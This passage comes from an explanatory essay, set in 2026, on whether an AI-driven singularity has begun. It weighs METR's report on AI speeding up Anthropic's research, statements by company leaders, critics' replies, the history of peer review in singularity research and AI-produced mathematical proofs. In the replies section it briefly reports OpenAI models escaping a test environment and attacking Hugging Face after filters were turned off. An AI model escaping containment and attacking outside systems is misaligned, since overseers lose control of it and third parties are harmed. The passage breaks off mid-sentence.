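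### A twofold speed-up

Anthropic has used a different kind of threshold in its safety policy, based on whether AI could double the pace of AI progress and sustain it. Unlike a list of tasks, this threshold concerns the process that is supposed to lead to an intelligence explosion.

The pace of development can double and stay doubled without an explosion. If AI makes half of the work of developing new models instantaneous and can't help with the rest, development becomes twice as fast but doesn't keep accelerating beyond its earlier trend. Progress that was exponential before remains exponential. Spending much more on chips could also double the pace without AI doing any research, so the threshold is of little use unless somebody can show that AI caused the change.

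The threshold could also be reached late. In the earlier example of an explosion, with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, the pace reaches twice its starting value only after ten doublings in the technology's performance, which make it a thousand times better. In practice, the jump in pace when AI took over the research would probably trigger the threshold sooner, if the company measured speed against the years before automation.

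Kendiukhov suggests a more mathematical sign. Exponential growth is a straight line on a logarithmic chart, so an upward bend could be a warning of a finite-time singularity. A one-off speed-up also bends the line, but the line then continues straight at a steeper slope, whereas an explosion keeps bending it upward. Telling them apart requires a good measure of AI progress and several measurements over time.

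The twofold threshold is reasonable for a company that wants a warning, because a false alarm does much less harm than a missed intelligence explosion. Crossing the threshold is not enough to show that a singularity has begun.

### Extraordinary claims

The astronomer Carl Sagan popularized the slogan "Extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence," and Thorstad applies the idea to the intelligence explosion. Bayes' theorem shows why an improbable claim needs strong evidence. If a claim starts with a probability of one in a thousand, evidence that is 100 times likelier if the claim is true than if it is false raises that probability to only about 9%. Raising it to 90% would require evidence that is about 9,000 times likelier if the claim is true.

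It is hard to decide how probable the singularity is before weighing the evidence for it. Someone who compares it with the many failed prophecies that the world was about to change forever will start with a very low probability, while someone who compares it with the agricultural and industrial revolutions will start higher, because big changes in growth have happened before. The definition also matters, because it takes much less evidence to believe that AI will double the speed of AI research than to believe that it will make machines a thousand times more intelligent in 18 months.

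Some researchers reply that the singularity deserves study even if it is improbable. Kendiukhov writes that even an extremely unlikely event justifies a closer look if its potential impact is huge, and Eden warns that if there is any truth in the concerns, "we cannot afford a 'policy vacuum'". This is a good reply to people who want to end the discussion, and it is compatible with Sagan's slogan because the slogan is about what to believe, not what to study. Suppose an event has a 1% chance of happening and would do a trillion dollars of damage. Research that reduced the damage by a thousandth would be worth ten million dollars in expectation, even though the event would still be very unlikely.

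High stakes don't make a claim more probable, and if they were enough to justify spending money, they would justify it for any story with a terrible enough ending. A claim should at least have a plausible mechanism before people spend money on it. The intelligence explosion has one, and people can measure parts of it at modest cost. Stronger action, such as halting a profitable technology, needs stronger evidence because it would cost more if the claim were wrong.

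### Scoring the four definitions

The table below scores each definition as stated by its best-known or most careful supporter: Kurzweil for accelerating change, Vinge for the limit on prediction, Chan and colleagues for the intelligence explosion, and Nordhaus for explosive growth. A high score means that the claim is testable, not that it is true. Explosive growth scores best, though it has so far failed most of Nordhaus's tests. The intelligence explosion has the clearest account of how it would happen inside AI research, but it has no date, so its supporters can always say it is still to come.

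| Criterion | Accelerating change | Limit on prediction | Intelligence explosion | Explosive growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated definition | Partly: no threshold for "so rapid" | Partly: Vinge moves between a weak and a strong form | Partly: years of advances in months, but no exact starting point | Yes: growth above 20% a year |
| Measurable quantity | Partly: computing per dollar, but not how deeply life has changed | Partly: the accuracy of forecasts | Partly: the speed of AI progress, measured indirectly | Yes: economic output |
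| Mechanism | Partly: better tools build better tools, but a new method may not arrive in time | Partly: explains why superhuman minds would be hard to predict, less so how they arise | Yes: AI does AI research, and returns outpace rising difficulty | Yes: capital replaces labour |
| Date or range | Yes: 2045 | Yes: 2005 to 2030 | No | Partly: a rough projection to about 2100 |
| Result that would count against it | Partly: an ordinary 2045, if people can agree on what is ordinary | Yes: no superhuman minds by the end of 2030 | Partly: AI does nearly all AI research and progress barely speeds up | Yes: productivity and capital's share of income stay flat as AI spreads |
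| Comparison with ordinary explanations | Partly: Kurzweil combined fifteen lists of milestones, which may share a bias | No: ordinary automation could produce Vinge's warning signs | Partly: bigger computers may explain some of the gains credited to software | Yes: Nordhaus considered housing and errors in the statistics |

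## The claim that the singularity has already begun

Since June 2025, leaders of three AI companies have said that the singularity is under way. Their statements are brief and don't include a threshold that others could check.

| Date | Speaker | Claim | What he seems to mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Sam Altman, OpenAI | We are past the event horizon | The climb to superintelligence has started |
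| January 2026 | Elon Musk, xAI | We have entered the singularity | Not stated |
| May 2026 | Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | We are in its early stages | The change has started but has far to go |
| 25 July 2026 | Altman | We are in the singularity | Not stated |
| 22 November 2026 | Musk | Superintelligence has arrived | Superhuman machines exist |

Altman's 2025 essay, *The Gentle Singularity*, is the fullest of these. He wrote that the takeoff had started, and he called the help that AI researchers already get from AI a "larval" version of recursive self-improvement. He used the image of the event horizon, which usually implies that what lies beyond it can't be predicted, but he went on to predict what AI would do in 2026 and 2027. A year later he made the claim without qualification, saying on the *Relentless* podcast, "We're now, like, in the singularity" (ABC News, *OpenAI CEO Sam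 Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*, 2026). He said that he and others used to talk about this moment at lunch "in a very not-serious way", and that he expected it to be hugely positive.

Hassabis made a weaker claim. Live Science lists him among those who suggest that we are in the early stages of the singularity, which could be true even if the change takes decades.

Musk's November post is hard to quote accurately. El Cronista, an Argentine newspaper, gives it in English as "Undeniable superintelligence has arrived. Welcome to the singularity", but the article's web address has "unequivocal" instead of "undeniable". The article also quotes him as writing "Accept new mind-blowing feat achieved by superintelligence", which is unnatural English. The newspaper probably translated his posts into Spanish and back, so only their general meaning is reliable.

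Musk was replying to a joke about the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about where a certain function equals zero. Two days earlier, Levent Alpöge, a researcher at Anthropic, had announced that he and the company's AI, Claude, had proved the hypothesis. Musk didn't say which model he considered superintelligent. Superintelligence requires extraordinary ability in nearly every field, while the proof, if correct, shows it in one part of mathematics and was achieved together with a human mathematician.

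### The case for the claim

Someone can claim that the singularity has begun without claiming that it has gone far. Self-reinforcing growth looks much like ordinary growth at first, and most people's jobs and governments would carry on as before. The important questions are whether AI is already speeding up AI research and whether anything is about to stop it. The best evidence on both is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which attributes most of the doubled pace at Anthropic to AI and reports no significant obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months.

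Recent results in mathematics make the claim easier to believe. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted on the economist Noah Smith's blog Noahpinion, recalls that AI models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023. Three years later, he says, a model solved one of the most famous open problems in mathematics in 88 hours. Patel argues that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics AI has become so good at, because persistence and the ability to connect distant ideas help in both, and because in both a computer can check answers and give the AI thousands of rounds of practice.

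He expects an automated researcher to do about fifty times as much work in a week as a human. The arithmetic is roughly right, because a machine that works ten times as fast as a person, for 168 hours a week instead of 40, does 42 times as much.

The comparison with mathematics is weaker. A computer can check a formal proof quickly, but a researcher who wants to know whether a training method works in a very large model may have to train one, which can take three months. AI could become very good at the parts of AI research that give quick results and still be slowed by experiments that take much longer.

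Smith thinks the difference between steady and explosive progress matters less than people suppose. He expects AI to become superhuman in most fields within a fairly small number of years even if progress stays at its current steady rate. That would be enough for Kendiukhov's weak singularity, in which machines overtake humans, but it would not support Altman's talk of recursive self-improvement, because progress can be fast for years without AI causing it.

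### The replies

Gary Marcus, who places the singularity beyond AGI, thinks AI hasn't even reached AGI, "no matter how you slice it". He attributes the July attack on the AI company Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment, to a failure of ordinary precautions. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block such behaviour.

Jon Crowcroft, the Cambridge professor who blames the same incident on poor isolation, scorns the claim but accepts part of the idea behind it. He told Live Science that the point at which AI improves mainly by coding and optimising itself is "certainly a thing slowly arriving". He sees nothing new in this, because people have used tools to make better tools since the Stone Age, and programmers have long used compilers, which translate code into machine instructions, to build better compilers.

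Feedback between tools does not always lead to an explosion. Programmers have long used compilers to build better compilers, for example, without causing one. But compilers are less useful for predicting what AI will do, because people had to design every improvement. If AI also begins to choose and test the improvements, the amount of design work done will no longer depend on the number of human engineers.

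Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, answered Musk by pointing to what AI still can't do in the physical world. He wrote that he had just learned we have superintelligence, "but we still don't have level 5 self-driving", meaning a car that can drive itself in all conditions. A 17-year-old learns to drive in about 20 hours, and robots still can't do what an untrained 8-year-old can.

This is a strong reply to Musk's claim of superintelligence, but a weak one to the claim that only an intelligence explosion has started. AI research takes place mostly on computers, so a system that can't drive may still improve a learning algorithm. The comparison also leaves out the 17 years a learner spends seeing and moving before the 20 hours of driving lessons.

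Some of the evidence against the claim quickly became outdated. Live Science cited ARC-AGI-3, a test of whether AI can work out unfamiliar tasks. The best model had scored 30.2% on 24 July, but about six weeks later OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under the test's standard conditions. AI still trails people, who can solve all the tasks, but a critic who relies on a particular score may have to replace it within months. Anil Seth's objection that AI is very good at coding and proofs but much worse at common sense doesn't depend on any single test.

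Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, has opposed calls to slow AI development, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* This doesn't show what he thinks about the singularity, because a person could oppose a slowdown either because he expects no intelligence explosion or because he looks forward to one.

Nearly everyone in this dispute has a commercial interest. Altman, Musk and Hassabis lead companies that sell AI, and investors will pay more for a company that seems close to superintelligence. Huang sells chips to such companies and would lose sales in a slowdown. LeCun founded AMI Labs, a start-up pursuing a different approach from today's language models, so he benefits if people think those models are reaching their limits. Marcus has written books that criticise current AI. Crowcroft, an academic with no obvious stake,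 accuses Musk, OpenAI and Anthropic of "talking nonsense just to keep the hype afloat".

But hype doesn't explain all of their behaviour. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Musk's company, by then called SpaceXAI, all supported a call for a voluntary slowdown by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. They could lose money in a slowdown, though very little by only promising to support one.

### METR's report on Anthropic

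METR's staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, from mid-August to late October 2026. They examined test scores for released and unreleased models, the computing power used for each model, staff numbers and records of how employees used AI, and held about fifteen interviews. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the effort as equal to the work of about two and a half full-time people. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

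The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that this figure is sensitive to how researchers analyse the data. Anthropic had also published lower estimates in the system cards that accompany its new models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi puts those estimates at 1.5 or more for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 for Claude Haiku 5.5.

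| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier trend |
|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 system card | At least 1.5 times |
| Haiku 5.5 system card | About 1.7 times |
| METR, including Anthropic's newest unreleased models | 1.9 times |
| METR, including other developers' models | 1.4 times |
| METR, across other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About twice; 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising |

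The rise from 1.7 to 1.9 comes from new models that Anthropic hasn't released, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains. Three such models finished training between July and October. Someone who believes the singularity has begun would expect this rise, since the newest models should raise the estimate if progress is still accelerating, but outside researchers can't test those models.

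METR offers two explanations for the drop to 1.4 when other developers' models are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was and mean that the doubling is partly an illusion. Its models may also be less closely tuned to benchmarks than those of its competitors, in which case Anthropic's scores are the better guide to real ability.

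A single jump could also explain part of the change. In spring 2026, Benjamin Todd warned in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Claude Mythos, an unusually capable model Anthropic had announced in April, was only one data point. He thought its performance might come from an increase in computing power that Anthropic couldn't sustain. METR later concluded with confidence that training compute had not grown faster than before, which counts against his explanation.

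*dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redraws the chart from METR's report with a jump at Mythos. METR had argued that a jump alone doesn't explain the scores, but a jump followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before fits them quite well. In this version, AI research has still sped up, but by less than METR's headline figure.

#### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. This is a share of the increase in pace, not a share of the research. If the pace rose from 1 to 2, AI added about 0.8, so AI alone would have made progress about 1.8 times as fast. With the 1.4 figure, AI alone would have made it only about 1.3 times as fast. METR also thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

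Interviews with Anthropic's staff suggest that AI contributes a lot to research. Staff told METR that it speeds up research mainly as an assistant, though there are signs that it will soon contribute more on its own. In informal polls, users of the company's most capable internal model said they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI.

METR treated these polls as very weak evidence. Staff answered with little effort, and an individual's speed doesn't measure the company's. The poll numbers are also hard to reconcile with the benchmark scores. If research effort had increased twelvefold and λ (the return to research effort) were 0.6, progress would be about 4.4 times as fast unless something else was holding it back. Doubling the pace would take only about three times the effort. Either the employees overestimated their gains or much of their extra work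 had to wait for computing power.

Other surveys give the same reason for caution. METR (2026) surveyed people about their use of AI tools, and they reported a median threefold increase in speed but only a 1.4- to 2-fold increase in the value of their work. Workers may use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped as not worth the time.

Experiments have produced smaller effects. In early 2025, open-source software developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. In a follow-up, METR (2026) estimated that developers from the original group took 18% less time with it, but the confidence interval ran from 38% less to 9% more. For new recruits, the estimate was 4% less. These follow-up estimates probably understate the benefit, because the experiment left out some of the developers and tasks that gained most from AI. The experiments also used older models than those at Anthropic,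 so they give more reason to distrust people's impressions than to reject METR's estimate.

#### What the report can't settle

AECI measures performance on tasks with answers that are easy to check. Progress may be slower on work where nobody can say in advance what a good answer looks like, such as deciding which research question is worth a year's effort. METR says its estimate might be too high for this reason, and also because Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. The estimate might also be too low, because some growth rates have risen further in recent months and AECI has sometimes understated how much a model's practical usefulness has grown.

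METR's statement about obstacles is tentative. Its researchers saw no evidence that a shortage of computing power, data or new ideas would block progress within a year, but they changed their minds several times as they received more information. They also disagreed with each other about the overall speed-up.

McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who defended the redactions, accepts that they make METR's work harder to check, but argues that publishing what drives the speed-up would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster" (quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). His reason is plausible, since a company that really had found a way to accelerate AI research would have good reason to hide it. But a company with a weaker case could give the same reason, so the redactions are not evidence for or against Anthropic having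 sped up AI research.

NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that Anthropic invited METR in while preparing to sell shares to the public, in what could be the largest such sale ever. The timing matters because investors might pay more for a company whose AI is improving itself, though they might also worry about regulation. METR's report is still more credible than a company announcement, because METR was free to say that its conclusions depended on redacted evidence.

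### Anthropic's own measures

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads". The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. People still supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own Claude models to help rate it.

This share is too small to explain a doubled pace by itself. If Claude's 26% once took 26% of the staff's time and now takes none, the staff could do at most 1.35 times as much work. To double the pace, Claude would have to save half of their time, so most of the speed-up must come from its help with work that people lead. This agrees with what METR heard in interviews.

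Todd extrapolated the index and concluded that Claude would lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and plausibly do nearly all of it by the end of that year. This projection relies on a trend with no known cause. The tasks that Claude took over between February and August were presumably the easiest to hand over, so the rest may take longer.

Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the twofold threshold in its safety policy. Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company has already crossed it. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

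Her conclusion is reasonable but not certain. METR's central estimate is so close to two that a small error could change which side it falls on. The result also depends on the baseline, which the policy sets at the fastest pace that Anthropic sustained before AI contributed much to research. METR compared recent progress with progress from March 2024 to October 2025. If Anthropic sustained a faster pace before then, the true ratio is lower. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed an early warning threshold by 15 July, but agreed that catastrophic risks from those models were low.

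Anthropic's case has improved since the beginning of the year. METR (2026) criticised the company's February risk report for relying on a staff survey with a small sample and overly broad questions. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked how much AI could accelerate research before automating all of it. The newer evidence concerns this kind of acceleration.

### The wider trend in AI ability

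Epoch AI's own index, the ECI, covers models from all the major developers. If AI had started to accelerate research across the industry, the best ECI score should now be rising faster than before.

AI progress sped up in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the best score on its index of AI capabilities has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, about 90% faster than before. For *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI researchers fitted several curves, including a straight line and a hyperbolic curve, to four measures of ability and compared how well each curve predicted results left out of the fitting. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. The main cause was reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem in steps before they answer.

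Since then, the ECI trend has been fairly straight. The best score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, which is about 16 points a year. The pace of AI progress can therefore nearly double because people invented a new method, and then stay at its new level.

AECI, by contrast, shows progress speeding up over the past year. Its current trend on METR's chart is about 29 points a year, which implies about 15 before October 2025. If the two scales are comparable, Anthropic's models used to improve at the same rate as the industry's best score and now improve nearly twice as fast. Some of the difference comes from unreleased models, which the public ECI leaves out. Anthropic's models may also have been behind the best ones and caught up, which would let them improve faster than the industry's best score without the whole field speeding up.

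### Research tasks at OpenAI

Test scores matter less than whether AI can do the research itself. In September 2026, OpenAI published figures on research tasks that its staff give to AI. Of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that AI completed successfully, more than half still needed a person to step in. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used data from OpenAI and Google to challenge forecasts of a coming singularity. Many of these forecasts rely on METR's task horizons, which measure AI by how long a skilled person would need for the tasks it can complete at a given success rate. If the trend in task horizons continues, by 2027 AI should be able to do tasks that take people years.

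Naam found much shorter horizons in real research. At a success rate of 80%, OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than would be expected from the METR trend or from *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of an intelligence explosion. He blames the choice of test tasks. Researchers need tasks that a computer can mark right or wrong, but real work is messier and harder to judge.

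He is right that people shouldn't treat a benchmark horizon as a measure of what AI can do in an office or laboratory. His evidence against acceleration is less conclusive, because four months is a short period and the work may have changed. As AI improves, staff may give it harder tasks of the same length, which would hold down its success rate.

His figures also leave out most of Anthropic's work, because the company hasn't published comparable data. Naam and METR could therefore both be right. AI may be improving quickly on clear tasks and slowly on messy ones, and one company may be ahead of another. The chance of an intelligence explosion depends on how much of AI research consists of messy tasks, and no one has measured this well.

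In an earlier post, which Smith summarises on Noahpinion, Naam also argued that each gain in AI ability should speed up research less than the one before, and that further progress will need exponentially more money and computing power. At the time, he saw no sign that AI progress was accelerating. METR's report has since provided some evidence of acceleration, at least at Anthropic, but the ECI trend for the industry as a whole is still straight, which supports his view.

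### The rising cost of progress

The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas accept that AI progress has accelerated, but according to Noahpinion, they show that each unit of progress has cost more than the one before. They also estimated an economic model of recursive self-improvement and concluded that new ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an intelligence explosion less likely.

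Rising difficulty doesn't rule out an explosion as long as λ stays above β. Dollar costs are also an imperfect measure of difficulty, because AI companies compete for the same chips and the same few hundred researchers, which can raise prices even when ideas are no harder to find. Still, companies have paid for the recent acceleration with money from investors and customers, and an explosion that depends on ever larger payments will stop when those payments stop growing.

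### The claim under each definition

The singularity has not begun under the accelerating-change definition. Kurzweil's 2005 definition requires a pace of change that transforms human life irreversibly, and a doubled rise in one company's test scores falls far short of that. ABC News mentions thousands of job cuts that companies attribute to AI, but industries have often cut jobs because of new technology before. Kurzweil's 2024 definition requires people to merge with AI, and no one has done so.

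The claim is no stronger if the singularity is defined as a limit on prediction. Forecasters have misjudged how fast AI would advance this year, but people can understand and correct those errors. According to thezvi, METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted that AI would speed up research by only 15% to 30% in 2026. Thezvi thinks the acceleration at Anthropic is several months ahead of *AI 2027*, while Naam thinks real research tasks are well behind it. People who can still compare events with a forecast in this way have not reached a point beyond which they can't forecast.

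Outsiders find it hard to predict what Anthropic's next models will do. Much of the difficulty comes from secrecy and would go away if the company had to disclose its data. The limit Vinge described would remain even if every company published all its data, because people would not be able to follow the machines' reasoning. His deadline of 2030 hasn't passed, so his prediction could still come true.

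The claim is a serious possibility only if the singularity is defined as an intelligence explosion. AI is probably speeding up AI research at Anthropic, but a doubled pace falls short of Chan and colleagues' standard of years of advances in months. At three times the old pace, which METR would not find surprising, two years of progress would take eight months. That arguably meets the standard, but only because its wording is loose. Chan and colleagues describe a dramatic acceleration, and fitting even two years of progress into three months would require eight times the old pace.

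Cotra notes that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds, but a single doubling can't show that the acceleration will compound. More measurements could settle this fairly soon. If Anthropic's pace is still about twice the old rate in late 2027, the 2026 speed-up will look like the one that reasoning models brought in 2024. If the pace has reached four or five times the old rate without a matching increase in computing power, the claim that an intelligence explosion began in 2026 will be hard to dismiss.

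Explosive economic growth has not begun. Nordhaus's threshold is growth of 20% a year, and Brynjolfsson's optimistic estimate of US productivity growth in 2025 was 2.7%. Smith suggests that growth from AI may come in bursts. Electricity and computerised machinery each raised productivity quickly in the places that adopted them, and then the gains ended. AI could do the same in one industry after another, and the whole economy would grow by 20% only if a large part of it had its burst at the same time.

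## How peer review has handled singularity research

In peer review, an editor sends a manuscript to specialists, who look for mistakes, ask for changes and advise whether to publish. Some work on the singularity has been peer reviewed, but much of the most influential work hasn't. Vinge's 1993 essay appeared in the proceedings of a NASA symposium, Kurzweil wrote books for the general public, and Yudkowsky published his account of three schools of thought on the singularity on his own institute's website. The 2026 evidence about Anthropic's speed-up all came from METR's report, the company's own documents and bloggers who reanalysed both, rather than from peer-reviewed journals.

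### What reviewers can check

Reviewers can ask an author who predicts an intelligence explosion to specify what would grow explosively. They can also rework the mathematics to see how much a result, such as Kendiukhov's short time to infinite intelligence, depends on one assumption.

Reviewers can also check data, though they often don't have time. Review before publication missed a spreadsheet error in Armstrong and Sotala's paper on AI predictions, which appeared in a conference volume. The error stood for four years, until Grace checked the public data.

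Reviewers cannot check whether a forecast will come true. The 1960 population formula appeared in *Science*, one of the world's most selective journals. A reviewer could have asked why the growth rate should keep rising, but could not have known that it would soon peak.

### The journals

The journal *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* published early work in the debate about accelerating change, including Modis's 2002 analysis of historical milestones and his 2006 critique of Kurzweil, *The Singularity Myth*. Better data later made the debate more useful. In *Superexponential long-term trends in information technology* (2011), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues tested six historical series on data storage, bandwidth and computing speed, five of which reached back to the nineteenth century. They could reject steady exponential growth in all six, but they could not reject growth with shrinking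 doubling times.

That supports Kurzweil's description of the past. It doesn't support his dates, and Nagy and his colleagues asked whether such trends could last.

The largest exchange was among philosophers. The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published Chalmers's article in 2010, then invited responses and printed 26 contributions in 2012. Verdicts ranged from the physicist Frank Tipler's *Inevitable Existence and Inevitable Goodness of the Singularity* to the philosopher Jesse Prinz's *Singularity and Inevitable Doom*. Hutter accepted most of Chalmers's argument. Others discussed side issues, such as how to confine a dangerous AI and whether a person could survive being uploaded to a computer.

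Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom wrote one of the most useful responses, which addressed Chalmers's argument from evolution. They pointed out that anyone who asks how hard intelligence is to produce must live on a planet where it evolved. We would find ourselves on such a planet whether intelligence evolves on most suitable planets or on one in a trillion, so our existence is weak evidence about the difficulty. They thought other evidence might still support the argument, such as abilities that evolved separately in several kinds of animal.

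In his reply, also published in 2012, Chalmers focused on the commentators who had engaged with his article in detail. He stood by his main conclusion, so the symposium didn't settle the question. But because the commentaries were published, unlike ordinary referee reports, readers could see which premises specialists disputed.

Later papers appeared in a wider range of journals:

| Work | Journal | What reviewers could check |
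|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues (2014) | *Journal of Experimental & Theoretical Artificial Intelligence* | Whether the grading scheme treats past predictions fairly |
| Walsh (preprint 2016, journal 2017) | *AI Magazine* | Whether each objection applies to the argument it attacks |
| Nordhaus (working paper 2015, journal 2021) | *American Economic Journal: Macroeconomics* | The growth model, the statistics and the calculations |
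| Thorstad (2024) | *Philosophical Studies* | Whether he states his opponents' arguments accurately, and whether his evidence of diminishing returns is relevant |

Reviewers had the most to check in Nordhaus's paper. A referee could have caught the arithmetic slip in his 2015 version with a simple calculation. Review can make such a paper more reliable without making it more up to date. The journal version came out six years after the working paper, and most of its data were even older.

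### How "Singularity Hypotheses" was made

*Singularity Hypotheses* was meant to show readers the disagreement. By 2009, its editors had been studying the subject for some time. They thought critics had made many valid points, but they couldn't work out exactly which arguments the critics were attacking.

Eden recounts that the organisers first tried to clear this up at conferences. In July 2009, they ran a track called "Technological Singularity and Acceleration Studies" at the European Conference for Computing and Philosophy in Barcelona, with speakers from the Singularity Institute, Dartmouth College and elsewhere. They ran another in Munich in October 2010. Participants discussed how to estimate the risks and whether AI might set off an arms race like that of the Cold War. None of them argued that people should ignore the risks of AI, which may help explain why the organisers concluded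 that a proper debate about the singularity had not yet taken place.

In October 2010, the book's editors called for essays from experts with opposing views, asking them to address each other. According to Eden, they invited almost every scientist and philosopher who had studied the subject. They had collected the essays by early 2012, and asked known critics to write a short rebuttal to each one, which Springer printed directly after the essay. Springer's records date the book to 2012, but the hardback came out in April 2013.

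The first part of the book covers the intelligence explosion, the second the risks of superintelligence, and the third human enhancement. The fourth contains essays by critics, including Bringsjord, Proudfoot and Chaisson. The original call for essays was for a book about "the singularity hypothesis", but the final title uses the plural, which better fits the many different claims people make about the subject.

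Eden calls the book the first peer-reviewed collection on superintelligence. He thinks the rebuttals set it apart from other books on similar topics and were a crucial contribution to the debate. He is judging his own project, but publishing rebuttals does have an advantage over ordinary review, because readers can see the objections and decide for themselves. However, a referee can insist that an author correct a mistake before publication, whereas a rebuttal leaves the mistake in print and may be too short to address more than one or two points.

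The book had less influence on public debate than the editors hoped. By 2016, Eden thought that sensational headlines had caricatured the subject and that the real debate had barely begun.

### Why so much work bypasses journals

The most obvious reason to publish outside journals is speed. The best score on ARC-AGI-3 doubled in about six weeks in 2026, while a journal can take a year or more to publish a paper. METR released its report on Anthropic within weeks of finishing the work. If it had waited for a journal, the models it studied might have been obsolete before the report appeared.

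Qualified reviewers are also scarce. A good reviewer of a paper on automated AI research needs to understand growth models, know how companies train large AI systems, and ideally have seen unpublished results. Many people with that knowledge work for those companies. So many well-known researchers worked on the September 2026 paper on intelligence explosions that an editor would have had trouble finding independent reviewers of similar standing.

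Work published outside journals can still receive criticism. METR criticised Anthropic's February risk report, and a forum user reanalysed METR's own report within weeks. Both critiques came faster than journal review and were at least as specific.

However, nobody organises this criticism. A popular post may attract dozens of careful readers while an equally important one gets none, and authors can ignore any criticism they receive. When a company publishes a document, it also decides what outsiders may see. A journal could refuse to publish a central finding that relied on redacted evidence, but a company can put such a report on its website without anyone's permission.

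arXiv, the main preprint server for computer science, screens submissions but doesn't peer-review them. On 31 October 2025, it announced that its computer science section would take review articles, which survey existing work, and position papers, which argue for a view, only after a journal or conference had reviewed and accepted them. Acceptance by a conference workshop is generally not enough. arXiv said that language models had made such papers quick to produce, and that it was receiving hundreds of review articles a month, many of them little more than annotated bibliographies. The rule doesn't apply to research papers, including research on how technology affects society.

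Walsh posted his paper in 2016, a year before *AI Magazine* published it. Under the new rule, moderators could easily treat it as a position paper and make him wait. Kendiukhov's paper would probably still count as research because it contains a model, although its assumptions about intelligence are at least as speculative as anything in Walsh's. The rule therefore favours speculative papers that contain equations. Its effect on the field is hard to measure because nobody can count the papers that were never submitted. Many authors will probably post their essays on forums or personal websites instead, where no one reviews them either.

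### OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts

Mathematicians can often check a result completely without access to the company or model that produced it. This makes mathematics a better test of AI's abilities than a company's account of its own productivity. But claimed results came so quickly in 2026 that checking them became a major problem.

In May, Castelvecchi (2026) found in a *Nature* feature, *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?*, that AI systems were still mostly reusing techniques from the literature. On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an AI model, many with claimed solutions to problems that had been open for years. Mehta puts the number at 719 in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*.

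Many of the manuscripts came with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument. OpenAI warned that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors. Mathematicians have to read those arguments themselves, and Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics* reports that the AI results since September have left them with thousands of pages to check.

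Bad proofs are also harder to spot than they used to be. A bad proof by a person often looks bad, because poor mathematicians tend to write poorly and emphasise the wrong things. Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, says in Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'* that AI has "broken that signal", because its arguments look convincing whether they are right or wrong.

Lean can't yet take over all of this work, because it can check a theorem only if its objects have already been defined. Algebraic geometry was a large gap until November, when the start-up Axiom Math announced that its AI agents had translated the Stacks Project, a reference work of about 7,654 pages, into Lean. Mehta also warns that computer checks of the OpenAI results can go wrong.

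Specialists have examined at least one of the October results, the proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, in some detail. The hypothesis is a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, and mathematicians saw it as a step towards the full problem. The Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating never expected to see it proved in his lifetime. In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, he says the proof combines many things that "people had toyed with" but had never managed to put together, which agrees with *Nature*'s description in May.

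Nobody appears to have published an independent check of the whole collection, so each result has to be judged separately. Without such a check, the number of manuscripts is weak evidence of anything beyond the model's writing speed.

Lean can guarantee that a conclusion follows from the definitions, but people have to decide whether those definitions are right. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, says in Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática* that OpenAI's earlier proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, passed tests with checkers that members of the Lean community had built themselves. Mathematicians still disagree about whether the theorem answers the original question.

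### The Riemann proof

The claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis has had a much more thorough check. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which for s greater than 1 is the sum

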